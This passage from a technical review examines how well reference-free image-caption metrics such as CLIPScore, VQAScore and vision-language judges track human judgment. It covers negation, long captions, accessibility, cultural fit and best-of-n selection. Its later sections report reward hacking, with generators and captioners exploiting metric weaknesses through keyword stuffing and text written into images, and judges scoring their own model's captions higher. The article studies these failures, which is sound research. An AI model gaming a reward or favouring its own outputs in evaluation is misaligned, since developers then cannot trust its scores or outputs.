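| BEiTScore, large | 55.5 | 43.3 | 34.5 |
| EXPERT | 40.0 | 46.0 | 28.3 |
| Random scores | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| CLIPScore, small | 35.5 | 11.3 | 8.5 |

The human result comes from crowd workers who saw one image and one caption at a time and said whether they matched. At least ten workers judged each combination, and its score was the share who said "yes".

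CLIPScore does worse than random scores because CLIP gives the two captions nearly the same vector. Here are four invented cosines:

| | Image A (plants around a lightbulb) | Image B (lightbulb around plants) |
|---|---|---|
| "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" | 0.300 | 0.258 |
| "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" | 0.298 | 0.260 |

Each image scores slightly higher with its own caption, so the example passes on the text score. But image A fits the words "plants" and "lightbulb" better, so it scores higher than image B with both captions, and the example fails on the image score and the group score. Random scores do better because they don't tend to favour one image.

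*Test-Time Matching* (2025) argues that the group score understates what models can do, and proposes a score based on matching the whole group at once. In the invented example, the true pairs add up to 0.560 and the false pairs to 0.556, so a program that had to assign one caption to each image would pair them correctly. This is a fair point about what CLIP has learned, but a reference-free metric scores each pair separately, and a user who compared the two generated images for the second caption would pick the wrong one.

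Models can fail on Winoground for reasons other than word order. One caption, "it starts with Z and ends with A", describes a picture of a zebra. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples required complex reasoning and 12.5% contained unusual text.

VQAScore's rise from 44.8 to 75.5 comes entirely from a newer underlying model. Ramos and colleagues ran VQAScore with eleven models, and some of these give scores that correlate equally well with human ratings but differ widely on Winoground. With InternVL3.5-14B, VQAScore's correlation with the ratings in GenAI-Bench is 0.658 and its Winoground group score is 40.7. With Qwen3.8-27B, the correlation is 0.659 and the group score is 63.2.

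A metric can become better at detecting errors while agreeing less with human rankings. When Ramos and colleagues let Qwen3.5-27B reason before answering, VQAScore's group score rose from 75.5 to 78.2, but its correlation on a sample of 600 generated images fell from 0.712 to 0.664. Reasoning pushes the probability of "yes" towards 0 or 1, which helps to separate two captions but produces ties when the metric ranks many images.

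### Captions that mention what is absent

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduced NegBench, which tests whether a metric can identify the one true caption among four. The captions follow three templates: "This image includes A", "This image does not include B" and "This image includes A but not B". A language model then rephrased them to sound more natural.

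The small CLIP model got at most 39% right on any image set, where guessing would get 25%. On one set, it was right 82% of the time when the true caption was affirmative but only 3% of the time when the true caption was negated. Larger CLIP models and newer encoders such as SigLIP were no better.

A result of 3% is far below chance, so something must systematically favour the wrong captions. Alhamoud and colleagues found that CLIP gives "a dog" and "no dog" almost the same vector. For a photograph of a kitchen with a table and no people, the false caption "This image does not include a table" gets a higher cosine than the true caption "This image does not include people", because it mentions something that is in the photograph.

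Question-answering metrics that always treat "yes" as the right answer make the same mistake for a different reason. They penalise the true caption because the correct answer to "Are there people?" is "no", and reward the false one because the answer to "Is there a table?" is "yes". Ramos and colleagues found that 87% of the questions generated from true negated captions should be answered "no".

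The results below are for NegBench captions of everyday photographs, and all the metrics use Qwen3.5-27B. The middle columns give accuracy for each kind of true caption.

| Metric | Affirmative | Negated | Both combined | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TIFA (expects "yes") | 48.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 19.1 |
| DSG (expects "yes") | 73.1 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 34.7 |
| VQAScore | 88.5 | 84.4 | 81.0 | 84.7 |
| Depict's agreement rule | 91.2 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 88.3 |

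The agreement rule also rewards two matching "no" answers. It uses the same questions and model as Soft-TIFA, so the whole difference between them comes from the scoring rule. VQAScore avoids the problem because its single question contains the entire caption, including the "not".

An overall correlation can hide this failure. Soft-TIFA's correlation with human ratings on GenAI-Bench is 0.546 over all prompts but only 0.062 on prompts with negation. A developer who saw only the overall figure would not know that the metric barely tracks human ratings on prompts such as "a clown without a balloon".

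A better rule still needs a model that can answer the questions. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *NegVQA*, tested 20 vision-language models and found that overall they performed substantially worse on negated questions than on the original ones. Newer models vary a lot. VQAScore's accuracy on NegBench is 50.6% with Gemma-4-12B and 84.7% with Qwen3.5-27B. A model can also misread the image. In one case, Depict correctly expected no bottle, but the model wrongly detected one, so the true caption ranked third out of four.

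### Errors after the cut-off

CLIP's length limit (77 tokens in the released code, 76 in the original paper) is roughly 60 words. Most controlled-error tests use short captions or put the error near the start, so they don't test errors beyond this limit. BEiTScore's developers built LongCapVLCP to test such errors, using GPT-4o to insert them after the 77th token in 2,333 long descriptions. Another 597 items test whether a metric detects incorrect transcriptions of text in the picture, and these don't have to exceed the limit.

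CLIPScore got 0% of the long descriptions right. The correct description and its altered copy are identical up to the cut-off, so they get the same score, and the test counts a tie as an error. The AUC gives half credit for ties, so CLIPScore's AUC is exactly 50, the same as guessing. On the items about text in the picture, the small CLIPScore got 81.7% right.

| Metric | Accuracy, late errors | AUC, late errors |
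|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore, small or large | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| Long-CLIP, large | 69.2 | 54.0 |
| VQAScore, original model | 86.1 | 72.1 |
| BEiTScore, large | 90.7 | 68.5 |
| EXPERT | 94.3 | 70.3 |

Long-CLIP encodes the whole description, but a single wrong word changes the text's vector very little. The other three metrics usually score the correct description higher than its altered copy. Their AUCs are much lower than their accuracies because one error in a long text lowers the score by less than scores vary between images. A fixed threshold would therefore miss many of these errors.

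The test shows the worst case for CLIPScore, since every error in the long descriptions is in text that it ignores. *HalDec-Bench* (2025), which collects mistakes made by captioning models, found that wrong sentences were most common in second to fourth position and less common in first. Some of those sentences fall within the first 60 words, which CLIPScore does process. In a 200-word description, however, it ignores more than two-thirds of the text.

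### Planted errors and real ones

A metric's failure on swapped nouns may matter little if captioning models rarely swap nouns. In *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023) objected that the wrong captions in FOIL and Winoground were unlike what models write. They used a model's own mistakes instead. A vision-language model answered questions about photographs, and a language model turned each question and wrong answer into a sentence. They paired this sentence with one that gave the right answer.

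In 38,383 such pairs, CLIPScore failed to rank the correct sentence higher 46.3% of the time. PAC-S (the predecessor of PAC-S++) and UMIC (a metric trained to tell references from altered captions) failed at almost the same rate. People failed in 15.4% of cases. About a tenth of the supposedly wrong answers were right, but this hardly affects the result. If CLIPScore failed on half of those pairs by chance, its failure rate on the rest would be (46.3 − 5) / 0.9 = 45.9%.

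The two sentences in a pair had an average word overlap of 0.725, where 1 means the same words, compared with 0.224 for correct and incorrect captions in Composite. This supports the explanation for BEiTScore's results, because a set whose wrong captions use mostly different words can't test whether a metric detects one wrong detail.

Other experiments in the study showed that naming objects in the image could raise CLIPScore even when the sentence was wrong or its words were out of order. For a photograph with a giraffe, "The color of the grass is giraffe" scored 0.736 on a rescaled CLIPScore, while the same sentence with the correct word, "brown", scored 0.405. Sentences that listed three objects in the image averaged 0.561, and those that mentioned one averaged 0.449. The three-object sentences still averaged 0.540 with their words shuffled.

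UMIC, which was trained on planted errors, scored a shuffled sentence at least as high as the original in only 9% of cases, compared with 34% for CLIPScore. But it was no better than CLIPScore at catching plausible wrong answers. BEiTScore's gains on planted errors may therefore not carry over fully to real errors.

More recent evidence suggests that real errors are harder to find than planted ones. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had annotators correct long captions that Gemini-3-Pro had written for 1,000 images, including photographs, charts and film posters. They then planted new errors in the corrected captions and kept only those that a language model couldn't detect without the image. Vision-language models had to mark the wrong words in both the original captions and the ones with planted errors. The F1 score, where 1 is perfect, combines the share of marked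 words that are wrong with the share of wrong words that the model marked.

| Model | F1, planted errors | F1, real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The other two models did about as badly as Gemini-3-Pro at finding Gemini-3-Pro's mistakes, so the poor results probably don't come only from a model's difficulty in finding its own mistakes. The real and planted errors also differed in type. Annotators found 8 real errors about the scene and 1 about the camera, while the planted set had 86 about the scene and 92 about the camera. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination detection across many benchmarks, warns that performance on synthetic errors "does not necessarily transfer to naturally occurring model failures".

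Marking the wrong words in a caption is harder than scoring the better of two captions higher, so these figures don't directly measure how well reference-free metrics would do. They do suggest that a metric will be less accurate on real errors than on planted ones. Planted errors are more useful for comparing systems than for estimating accuracy on real errors, because the models that Wang and colleagues tested ranked in a broadly similar order on both kinds.

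Most of these tests also only turn true captions into false ones, so they don't show whether a metric detects that a true caption leaves out the main subject. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), which tests vision-language judges with altered texts, includes 64 cases where an important detail is missing and 67 where the description has become too general.

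## Testing the score where the text does more than describe the picture

CLIPScore's good results on literal captions don't show how well it scores texts with other purposes. A newspaper reader, for example, wants to know who is in the photograph, while a blind person on a shopping site may want to know what the clothes look like.

### Alt-text, clip art, engaging captions and news

Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on four collections of other kinds.

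| Collection | What people judged | CLIPScore | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-text on Twitter | Usefulness, from 0 to 3 (2,800 ratings) | Tau-c of 48.4 points | 25 for length alone, 15 for the best purely reference-based metric |
| Clip art | Which of two captions is closer to a reference (400 pairs) | Well above 53% | 53% with shuffled images |
| Personality captions | Which of two captions is more engaging (2,400 pairs) | Higher for the literal caption in 80% | People preferred the engaging one in 65% |
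| News captions | Which of two captions is closer to the published one (106 photographs) | 65% accuracy | 93% for METEOR |

Screen readers speak alt-text aloud to people who can't see the image. The Twitter images included screenshots and memes, and CLIPScore did almost as well on them as on Flickr8k-Expert. The comparison with reference-based metrics is less informative, because the collection had no references and Hessel and colleagues used the tweet's text instead.

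On clip art, CLIPScore did worse than the reference-based metrics, which had an advantage because the annotators also worked from references, as in Pascal-50S.

The personality captions were comments people wrote about a photograph in a given mood, such as dramatic or sympathetic. When an engaging caption was paired with a literal one, CLIPScore was higher for the engaging caption in only 20% of pairs, and people preferred the literal one in only 35%, so CLIPScore and people agreed on at most 55% of pairs. When both captions were meant to be engaging, CLIPScore matched people's choice 57% of the time, no better than choosing by length. BLEU-4, CIDEr and SPICE, which also don't measure how engaging a text is, matched it only 51% to 53% of the time.

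Two models wrote the news captions for photographs from the *New York Times*. In this collection, 95% of captions contain at least one name, and people often can't confirm a name or an event from the picture. For a photograph of a room, CLIPScore was higher for "The dining room at Elle Decor", while people preferred a caption that mentioned the Junior League of New York. The published caption said the home was on a tour by that organisation, which nobody could tell from the photograph. CLIPScore did better when the picture held a clue, such as Muhammad Ali's face or black-and-white film that suggested 1933 rather than 1977.

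METEOR's 93% probably overstates its lead, because it used the same published caption that the annotators had as their standard.

Pictures reveal even less in television news, where many frames show only a reporter or a studio and can't be used to check whether a caption gets the story right. *A Benchmarking Methodology to Assess Open-Source Video Large Language Models* (2026) reports average CLIPScores between 0.321 and 0.364 for all the models it tested on BBC videos. By itself, this narrow range is weak evidence that the score fails to separate good captions from bad ones, since CLIP's cosine similarities always fall in a narrow band.

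### Descriptions for blind and low-vision readers

The people who rated the Twitter alt-texts were sighted. For *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022), Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues collected ratings from 16 blind and low-vision people. The researchers placed each of 18 images in three different Wikipedia articles and had crowd workers write descriptions to fit the articles. The 16 participants read the articles and rated 68 of the descriptions, with four ratings per description.

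One of the paper's examples is a picture of a park with a gazebo and a sculpture. A detailed description of the gazebo is useful in an article on gazebos but not in an article on sculpture. CLIPScore is the same in both cases because it doesn't take the article as an input.

CLIPScore explained less than 1% of the variation in the participants' overall ratings (a correlation of 0.075). The length of the description explained 15%, with longer descriptions rated higher. The overall ratings depended about equally on relevance to the article and on how well the participants could imagine the picture.

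This seems to contradict the good result on Twitter. A likely explanation is that the Twitter collection contained more texts that plainly didn't fit their images. Each Wikipedia description was written for its image, so CLIPScore had few mismatches to detect. It could still detect mismatches, since its average fell from 0.73 to 0.43 when Kreiss and colleagues shuffled the descriptions.

They also built a version of CLIPScore that includes the article. With **d**, **i** and **a** for the vectors of the description, the image and the article, all of length one, the score is

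**d** · **a** + **d** · (**i** − **a**) / |**i** − **a**|.

The first term rewards similarity to the article, and the second rewards describing what the image adds to it. Without the division, the article would cancel out and leave the ordinary cosine.

Suppose the image and the sculpture article have a cosine of 0.20, so |**i** − **a**| = √(2 − 2 × 0.20) = 1.26. The other cosines below are also invented.

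| Description | Cosine with image | Cosine with article | Score with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazebo | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 + (0.32 − 0.50) / 1.26 = 0.36 |
| Sculpture | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 + (0.30 − 0.70) / 1.26 = 0.38 |

The ordinary cosine is higher for the gazebo description, but the new score is higher for the one that suits the article.

This change raised the correlation with the blind and low-vision participants' overall ratings from 0.075 to 0.201. With only 68 descriptions, the 95% confidence interval for the new correlation is about −0.04 to 0.42, so the improvement is encouraging but far from certain.

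Needs also vary with the task. In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, Kim, An and colleagues (2025) studied descriptions for navigation. Their blind and low-vision participants wanted a short overview followed by details, with directions and distances in metres or steps. They didn't want generic warnings to watch out for cars, and they disagreed about how much detail was best.

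Accuracy matters especially for blind readers because they can't check the text against the picture. *CANVAS* (2026) cites research in which blind users put too much trust in captions that sounded certain.

### Ten ways to make a description worse

In *ContextRef*, Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues combined human ratings made in context with tests using controlled errors. They took 204 images from Wikipedia with their alt-texts and articles, and sighted people rated each alt-text before and after seeing the image. Most of the metrics tested correlated at about 0.4 with the overall ratings people gave after seeing the image.

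They then made ten changes that should each lower the score. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the score fell, before and after the researchers trained the metrics further on these changes and on human ratings. "CLIP" is the version of CLIPScore that includes the article. "Frozen" combines CLIP with a language model and scores a description by how probable its words are, given the image and the article.

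| Change | CLIP, before | CLIP, after | Frozen, before | Frozen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of another image | 100.0 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Article from another image | 43.9 | 48.8 | 58.5 | 65.9 |
| Words shuffled | 67.6 | 91.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Names and dates replaced | 76.2 | 81.0 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| Wrong colours, clothes or ages | 89.3 | 89.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| Unmentioned object pasted into the image | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
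| Second half invented by a language model | 78.1 | 90.2 | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| Invented sentence added | 65.9 | 100.0 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 80.5 | 100.0 | 2.4 | 19.5 |
| Description repeated | 65.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Frozen fails when the description is repeated because it averages the log-probabilities of the words. The language model can easily predict the second copy, so if the first copy averages −3, the second might average −0.5, which raises the average for the whole text to −1.75. Using log-probabilities also makes Frozen good at detecting shuffled words, since jumbled text is improbable.

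The result for the wrong article is the most worrying. When a wrong article replaced the right one, CLIP's score fell in only 18 of 41 test cases, and further training raised that number only to 20. Yet including the article had improved the score's correlation with the judgments of blind and low-vision readers. That improvement therefore didn't show that the score could distinguish the right article from a wrong one.

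The training also lowered CLIP's correlation with human ratings from 0.36 to 0.30. With so few test descriptions, that drop could be chance.

### Eight things that shift the score

In *A Diagnostic Framework for Auditing Reference-Free Vision-Language Metrics*, Charles, Panda and colleagues (2025) examined how eight factors raise or lower CLIPScore and PAC-S on 5,000 everyday photographs. The factors were the wording of the caption, the look of the image, the number of objects, the kind of object, its size, its position, cultural terms, and deliberate damage to the image or text. The table shows some of the effects, as rank correlations with the score in the first four rows and as changes in the average score in the rest.

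| Factor | CLIPScore | PAC-S |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the caption | 0.211 | 0.149 |
| Number of named entities | – | 0.106 |
| Variety of colour in the image | −0.078 | 0.019 |
| Number of different objects | −0.084 | −0.080 |
| "African" added to the caption | −5.5% | −4.8% |
| "Arabian" added to the caption | −4.9% | −5.3% |
| People, compared with the average category | −16.2% | −11.6% |
| Wrong relative position ("left" for "right" or the reverse) | +1.7% | −0.7% |
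| Words in random order | −10.0% | −3.3% |

(For the wrong position, the paper prints +0.5% for CLIPScore, but its average scores of 0.2301 and 0.2340 differ by 1.7%.)

Scores were also higher when the object filled 60% to 80% of the image than when it was very small or filled almost the whole frame. A threshold might therefore remove correct captions of small objects.

Charles and colleagues collected no human ratings, so their audit doesn't show how often these shifts make a metric's ranking differ from people's. The percentages are also hard to compare between metrics because the scores have no natural zero and PAC-S values are generally much higher than CLIPScore values.

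The result for cultural terms is hard to interpret. The audit treats captions of the form "There is an African chair" as equivalent to "There is a chair", but if the chair in the photograph isn't African, a lower score is correct. "American" and "European" lowered the score less, which could reflect bias in CLIP or the fact that the photographs are mostly Western. To separate these explanations, researchers would need pictures for which the cultural term is known to be true.

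### Images that people from the culture would reject

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) asked five image-editing models to make a picture represent something from a particular country, such as traditional clothing in Korea. Each model repeated the edit five times on its own output. Seventeen experts from six countries rated the results for their own country, whose culture they knew first-hand.

After five edits, the average CLIPScore had risen by 0.7%, even though the human quality score had fallen by 44.2%. Averaging the results for individual models and countries gives a fall of about 41% in the human score.

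However, CLIPScore and the human score measure different things. The human score averages a rating for image quality and a rating for cultural representation, and doesn't include fit to the prompt. The experts rated fit to the prompt separately, and those ratings would make a fairer test of CLIPScore. Much of the fall in the human score was probably ordinary damage from repeated editing. An automatic score for visual appeal had a correlation of 0.78 with the human score, compared with 0.42 for CLIPScore. The human score also fell about as much for the United States (54%) as for Nigeria (55%), and much less for India (20%) and Kenya (17%).

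A prompt for a wedding in a particular country may not mention the clothes, though people there would notice at once if the clothes were wrong. *CulturalFrames* (2025) covers both expectations stated in the prompt and unstated ones like this, with 10,911 human annotations of images for ten countries. It found that existing metrics correlate poorly with people's judgements of cultural fit. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) uses pairs of images from this collection to test a metric designed for the unstated expectations.

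### Giving a judge more to go on

A vision-language judge might avoid some of these failures because it can take instructions and background information along with the image, but asking it the right questions is not enough. In *Culture in Action* (2025), two judges received the same questions about cultural faithfulness as the human annotators, and their correlations with the annotators were 0.10 and 0.20. The ordinary image-text metrics did worse, while a purpose-built metric that also penalises invented and exaggerated cultural details reached 0.42 and 0.47.

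*Exposing Blindspots* tried supplying background knowledge through a culture-aware metric, which retrieves Wikipedia passages, turns them into yes/no questions and has a vision-language model answer them from the image. According to the main text, the metric matched the experts' choice of the best of four images in 74% of cases and the worst in 84%. The detailed tables, which cover the unedited image as best and the fifth edit as worst, average only 48% and 67%. The paper has no version of the metric without the Wikipedia passages, so its results don't show how much they helped.

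In their navigation study, Kim and colleagues trained an evaluator that takes the user's request as an input, so the same description can get different scores for different requests. They report that it agrees with human ratings more closely than existing judges do. But sighted annotators provided those ratings, using criteria based on what a small group of blind and low-vision people had said they wanted. Agreement with these annotators is only indirect evidence of what blind users would prefer.

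Extra context can also make a judge less stable. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 vision-language models whether phrases such as "kicked the bucket" were figurative or literal in a given sentence, and told them to ignore any accompanying image. Adding an image of the correct meaning still changed 20.5% of the answers, and an image of the wrong meaning changed 19.4%.

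Agreement with people hardly changed, at 54.4% without an image, 53.7% with the correct one and 54.7% with the wrong one. The changes in individual judgments cancelled out, so overall agreement didn't reveal them. The experiment doesn't show that judges misuse helpful context, because the images were irrelevant by design and classifying idioms is a different task from rating captions. A developer who adds an article to a judge's input could check for the same instability by swapping in an unrelated article, as *ContextRef* does, and comparing the scores one by one.

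## Using the score to train or select models

Developers also use scores to select outputs, for example by generating 16 images for a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score, or to train the generator to produce images that score well. *BEiTScore* proposes its metric for both purposes. A correlation measured on a fixed set of outputs is weaker evidence for these uses, because selection depends on the few outputs with the highest scores, and training produces outputs that were not in the set.

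### What selection can gain

Suppose that the scores and the human quality of a prompt's images are jointly normal with correlation r, and measure both in standard deviations from the prompt's average. An image with score s then has an expected quality of r × s. If e(n) is the expected maximum of n normal draws, the best of n images has an average score of e(n), so

gain in quality = r × e(n).

For 16 images, e(n) is 1.77, so selecting with a metric that has r = 0.5 raises quality by 0.88 standard deviations, and selecting with a perfect metric raises it by 1.77. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a paper on machine-learning agents, derives the same formula and identifies it as the breeder's equation, which geneticists use to predict how much selective breeding will improve a population.

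The next table applies the formula to two Pearson correlations that Ramos and colleagues report for GenAI-Bench.

| Images to choose from | CLIPScore (r = 0.203) | r = 0.5 | Depict, largest model (r = 0.725) | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 1.25 | 1.82 | 2.51 |

Choosing from 4 images with Depict gains more than choosing from 100 with CLIPScore. CLIPScore would need roughly 5,000 images to catch up.

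These gains are probably overestimates, because the two correlations pool images for different prompts, while selection only compares images for the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the difference on text. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts, because much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tended to get good answers.

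Under the normal model, a metric's share of a perfect judge's gain equals r, so a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 predicts a share of 27%. GPT-5 achieved 21%. Ties probably explain part of the shortfall, since GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of pairs. In a separate test with two answers per choice, comparing the answers directly instead of scoring each one raised the share from 21% to 61%. Direct comparison didn't always help as much in Landesberg's stricter tests with four answers.

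### When more candidates make the result worse

The formula also assumes that the relation between score and quality holds for the very highest scores. Suppose instead that the top 1% of a generator's images by score are garish pictures that happen to please the metric. People rate them 2 out of 5 on average. They rate the next 9% at 4 and the remaining 90% at 3. These invented numbers give the following results:

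| Images to choose from | Chance that the winner is in the top 1% | Expected human rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.08 |
| 8 | 8% | 3.42 |
| 64 | 47% | 3.05 |
| 256 | 92% | 2.15 |

Using the score to choose from 8 images helps, but using it to choose from 64 is slightly worse than picking one at random. The garish images are too rare to have much effect on a rank correlation.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Whether or Where?* when such a decline can happen. In their model, the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and quality has an upper limit. If the errors are normally distributed, adding candidates never lowers the expected quality of the one selected. If extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, a very high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from high quality, and as candidates are added, the expected quality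 eventually falls back to that of a random choice. It can fall even lower if the errors are largest for bad outputs. In one simulation of this case, selection got worse with more candidates even though the score had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

Gui and colleagues tested public sets of 32 answers per prompt, written by four language models for five tasks, and found declines only in code generation. Their results don't cover images, but they suggest that picking the best of a few dozen outputs is fairly safe. A developer can check this directly by rating some outputs and finding the number of candidates beyond which quality stops rising.

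### What training changes

Training changes what a generator produces, while selection can only pick from what it already produces. In reinforcement learning, the generator makes several images for a prompt, a metric scores them, and training makes images like the high-scoring ones more likely. After thousands of rounds, a kind of image that was one in a million can become typical.

Researchers measured r on outputs from earlier generators. Training a generator to raise the score shifts its outputs away from that distribution, so the assumption behind r no longer holds. The generator will tend to learn to exploit any weakness in the metric, even one that hardly ever mattered in the original sample. The score then keeps rising while true quality stagnates or falls, which researchers call reward hacking or over-optimisation.

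### Two early cases

*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) trained a captioning model to maximise CLIPScore. The table compares this model with others trained for different goals.

| Training goal | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Finds the right image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate reference captions | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% |
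| CLIPScore and grammar | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% |

One caption from the model trained on CLIPScore alone ended with "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". CLIP treats a caption much like a bag of words, so piling up keywords in this way raises the score. The last column shows how often a search program found the right photograph from the caption. The garbled captions did better on this measure than even the human references, which reached 29.5%, but the search program was itself a CLIP model and so had the same weakness as the metric.

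For the last row, the researchers trained CLIP's text encoder to recognise captions with repeated, missing or shuffled words, and added a grammar score to the reward. Ten annotators then compared captions for 50 images. They preferred the new captions to those of the CIDEr-trained model by 51% to 31%, with the rest tied, despite the new captions' much lower CIDEr. So a fall in a reference-based metric is a warning sign but not proof of worse captions. The lead over the model that imitated references was only 49% to 42%, which could be chance.

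In the other case, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used a vision-language model, LLaVA, to describe each generated image, and rewarded the generator according to how similar the description was to the prompt. This worked for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original generator had never managed. But for prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number into the picture. One image showed eight turtles under the text "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA apparently took the writing as evidence of the count. The paper gives this as an example and doesn't report how often it happened.

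### Over-optimisation in current image generators

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro-1B with several rewards and tracked eight metrics during training. The rewards were HPS (a metric trained on human preferences), an object detector, a vision-language judge of prompt fit, and a combination of HPS and the detector.

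Training on a single reward mainly improved metrics of the same kind. The HPS-trained model made vivid, over-saturated pictures that fitted their prompts less well, while the models trained with the detector and the judge made simple, object-centred pictures with lower aesthetic scores. No reward consistently raised VQAScore. All four models produced malformed objects, such as distorted tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head.

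To see why the rewards didn't prevent this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompt, one with such a defect and one without. HPS scored the intact image higher in only 53% of pairs. The detector and the judge gave both images the same score in more than 70%. These metrics could agree well with people on ordinary images without reliably detecting deformed objects.

However, every trained model scored higher for realism than the original on WISE, another benchmark for image generators. Training with HPS, for example, raised the score from 0.36 to 0.45. Adding a reward that penalises malformed objects increased the HPS-trained model's realism score to 0.58, though its aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

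Metrics trained on the same human preferences can still lead to different flaws. *DiT-Reward* (2026) reports that training on HPSv3 tended to exaggerate saturation and contrast, while training on its own metric could give muted colours, stray faces and a weaker fit to the prompt.

### Pairwise rewards and several scorers

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to how a common training method uses scores. For each prompt, the method subtracts the images' average score from each image's score, then divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If four images score 0.301, 0.300, 0.300 and 0.299, the results are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 give the same results, so training treats a trivial difference of 0.001 like a difference of 0.3.

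Their remedy is to have a judge compare the images two at a time and use each image's share of wins as its reward. They trained the generator FLUX.1-dev with this method and with ordinary scores. In the table, UniGenBench is the share of prompt requirements that the images meet according to Gemini-2.5-Pro. They used none of the other three metrics as a training reward.

| Reward in training | UniGenBench | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
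|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward, turned into wins | 64.32 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pairwise judge | 69.46 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

With HPSv2, image quality collapsed at around step 160, with severe over-saturation, while the HPSv2 score kept rising. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. Converting UnifiedReward's scores into wins reduced this drift, which supports the explanation. But the conversion added only 0.7 points on UniGenBench, while the pairwise judge added another 5.1, so most of the gain on that benchmark came from using a different judge.

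The comparisons cost more time. With eight images per prompt, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3.

Combining scorers also helps, but only partly. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, HPS and the detector together gave steadier improvements than either alone, but the pictures stayed over-saturated. Wang and colleagues found that adding a CLIP reward to HPSv2 reduced the problem without removing it. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) adds that the highest reward an image can reach differs between prompts, and it uses prompt-specific limits instead of one target for all prompts.

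### Judges that favour related models

A judge can also distort selection between whole models if it favors output from its own model family. High scores for its own captions don't prove this, because those captions may be better. Suppose judge A gives its own captions 0.80 and B's captions 0.70, while judge B gives the same two sets 0.65 and 0.60. Both judges score A's captions higher, but the gap is 0.10 under judge A and 0.05 under judge B.

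Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 12 vision-language models in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*. Each model captioned 4,500 photographs and scored all 54,000 captions, once with references and once without. They standardised the average scores twice, first to remove differences in how high each judge's scores were overall and then to remove differences in caption quality. A positive result means that a judge scores a model's captions higher than the other judges do, after allowing for how high its scores are overall.

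All 12 judges favoured their own captions, with or without references. Without references, the self-preference values ranged from 0.86 for Molmo to 3.03 for InternVL2.5, and the maximum possible with 12 judges is about 3.3. In one caption, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook wood for beehives and invented a beekeeper. It gave that caption a perfect 1.00, while most other judges scored it below their usual average.

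Related models also tended to favour one another. Among four models built on Qwen, 9 of the 12 values for pairs of different models were positive, and LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors. But these values measure how far a judge departs from the other judges, not from people, and they don't show how many points the preference adds to a score.

Agreement with people on the usual test sets doesn't reveal this bias. With the same instructions, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 had similar tau-c values on Nebula, 53.2 and 51.3 points, but their self-preference values were 1.08 and 3.03. Nebula's captions come from other models, so neither judge was scoring its own captions. A weighted combination of five judges lowered the self-preference value to 0.15. Its agreement with people was 53.5 points on Nebula and 57.3 on Flickr8k-Expert, where GPT-4o alone reached 59.7.

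### Checks after training

The most direct check is to collect new human ratings of the optimised outputs. *Z-Reward* (2026) does this for an image generator, using prompts that were not used in training. Raters who did not know which model made which image judged whether the optimised model's image was better than, as good as or worse than another model's. They preferred the optimised model overall, which is much better evidence of improvement than a rising reward. Developers who also want to keep training on the metric can collect ratings of individual new images and recompute the within-prompt correlation.

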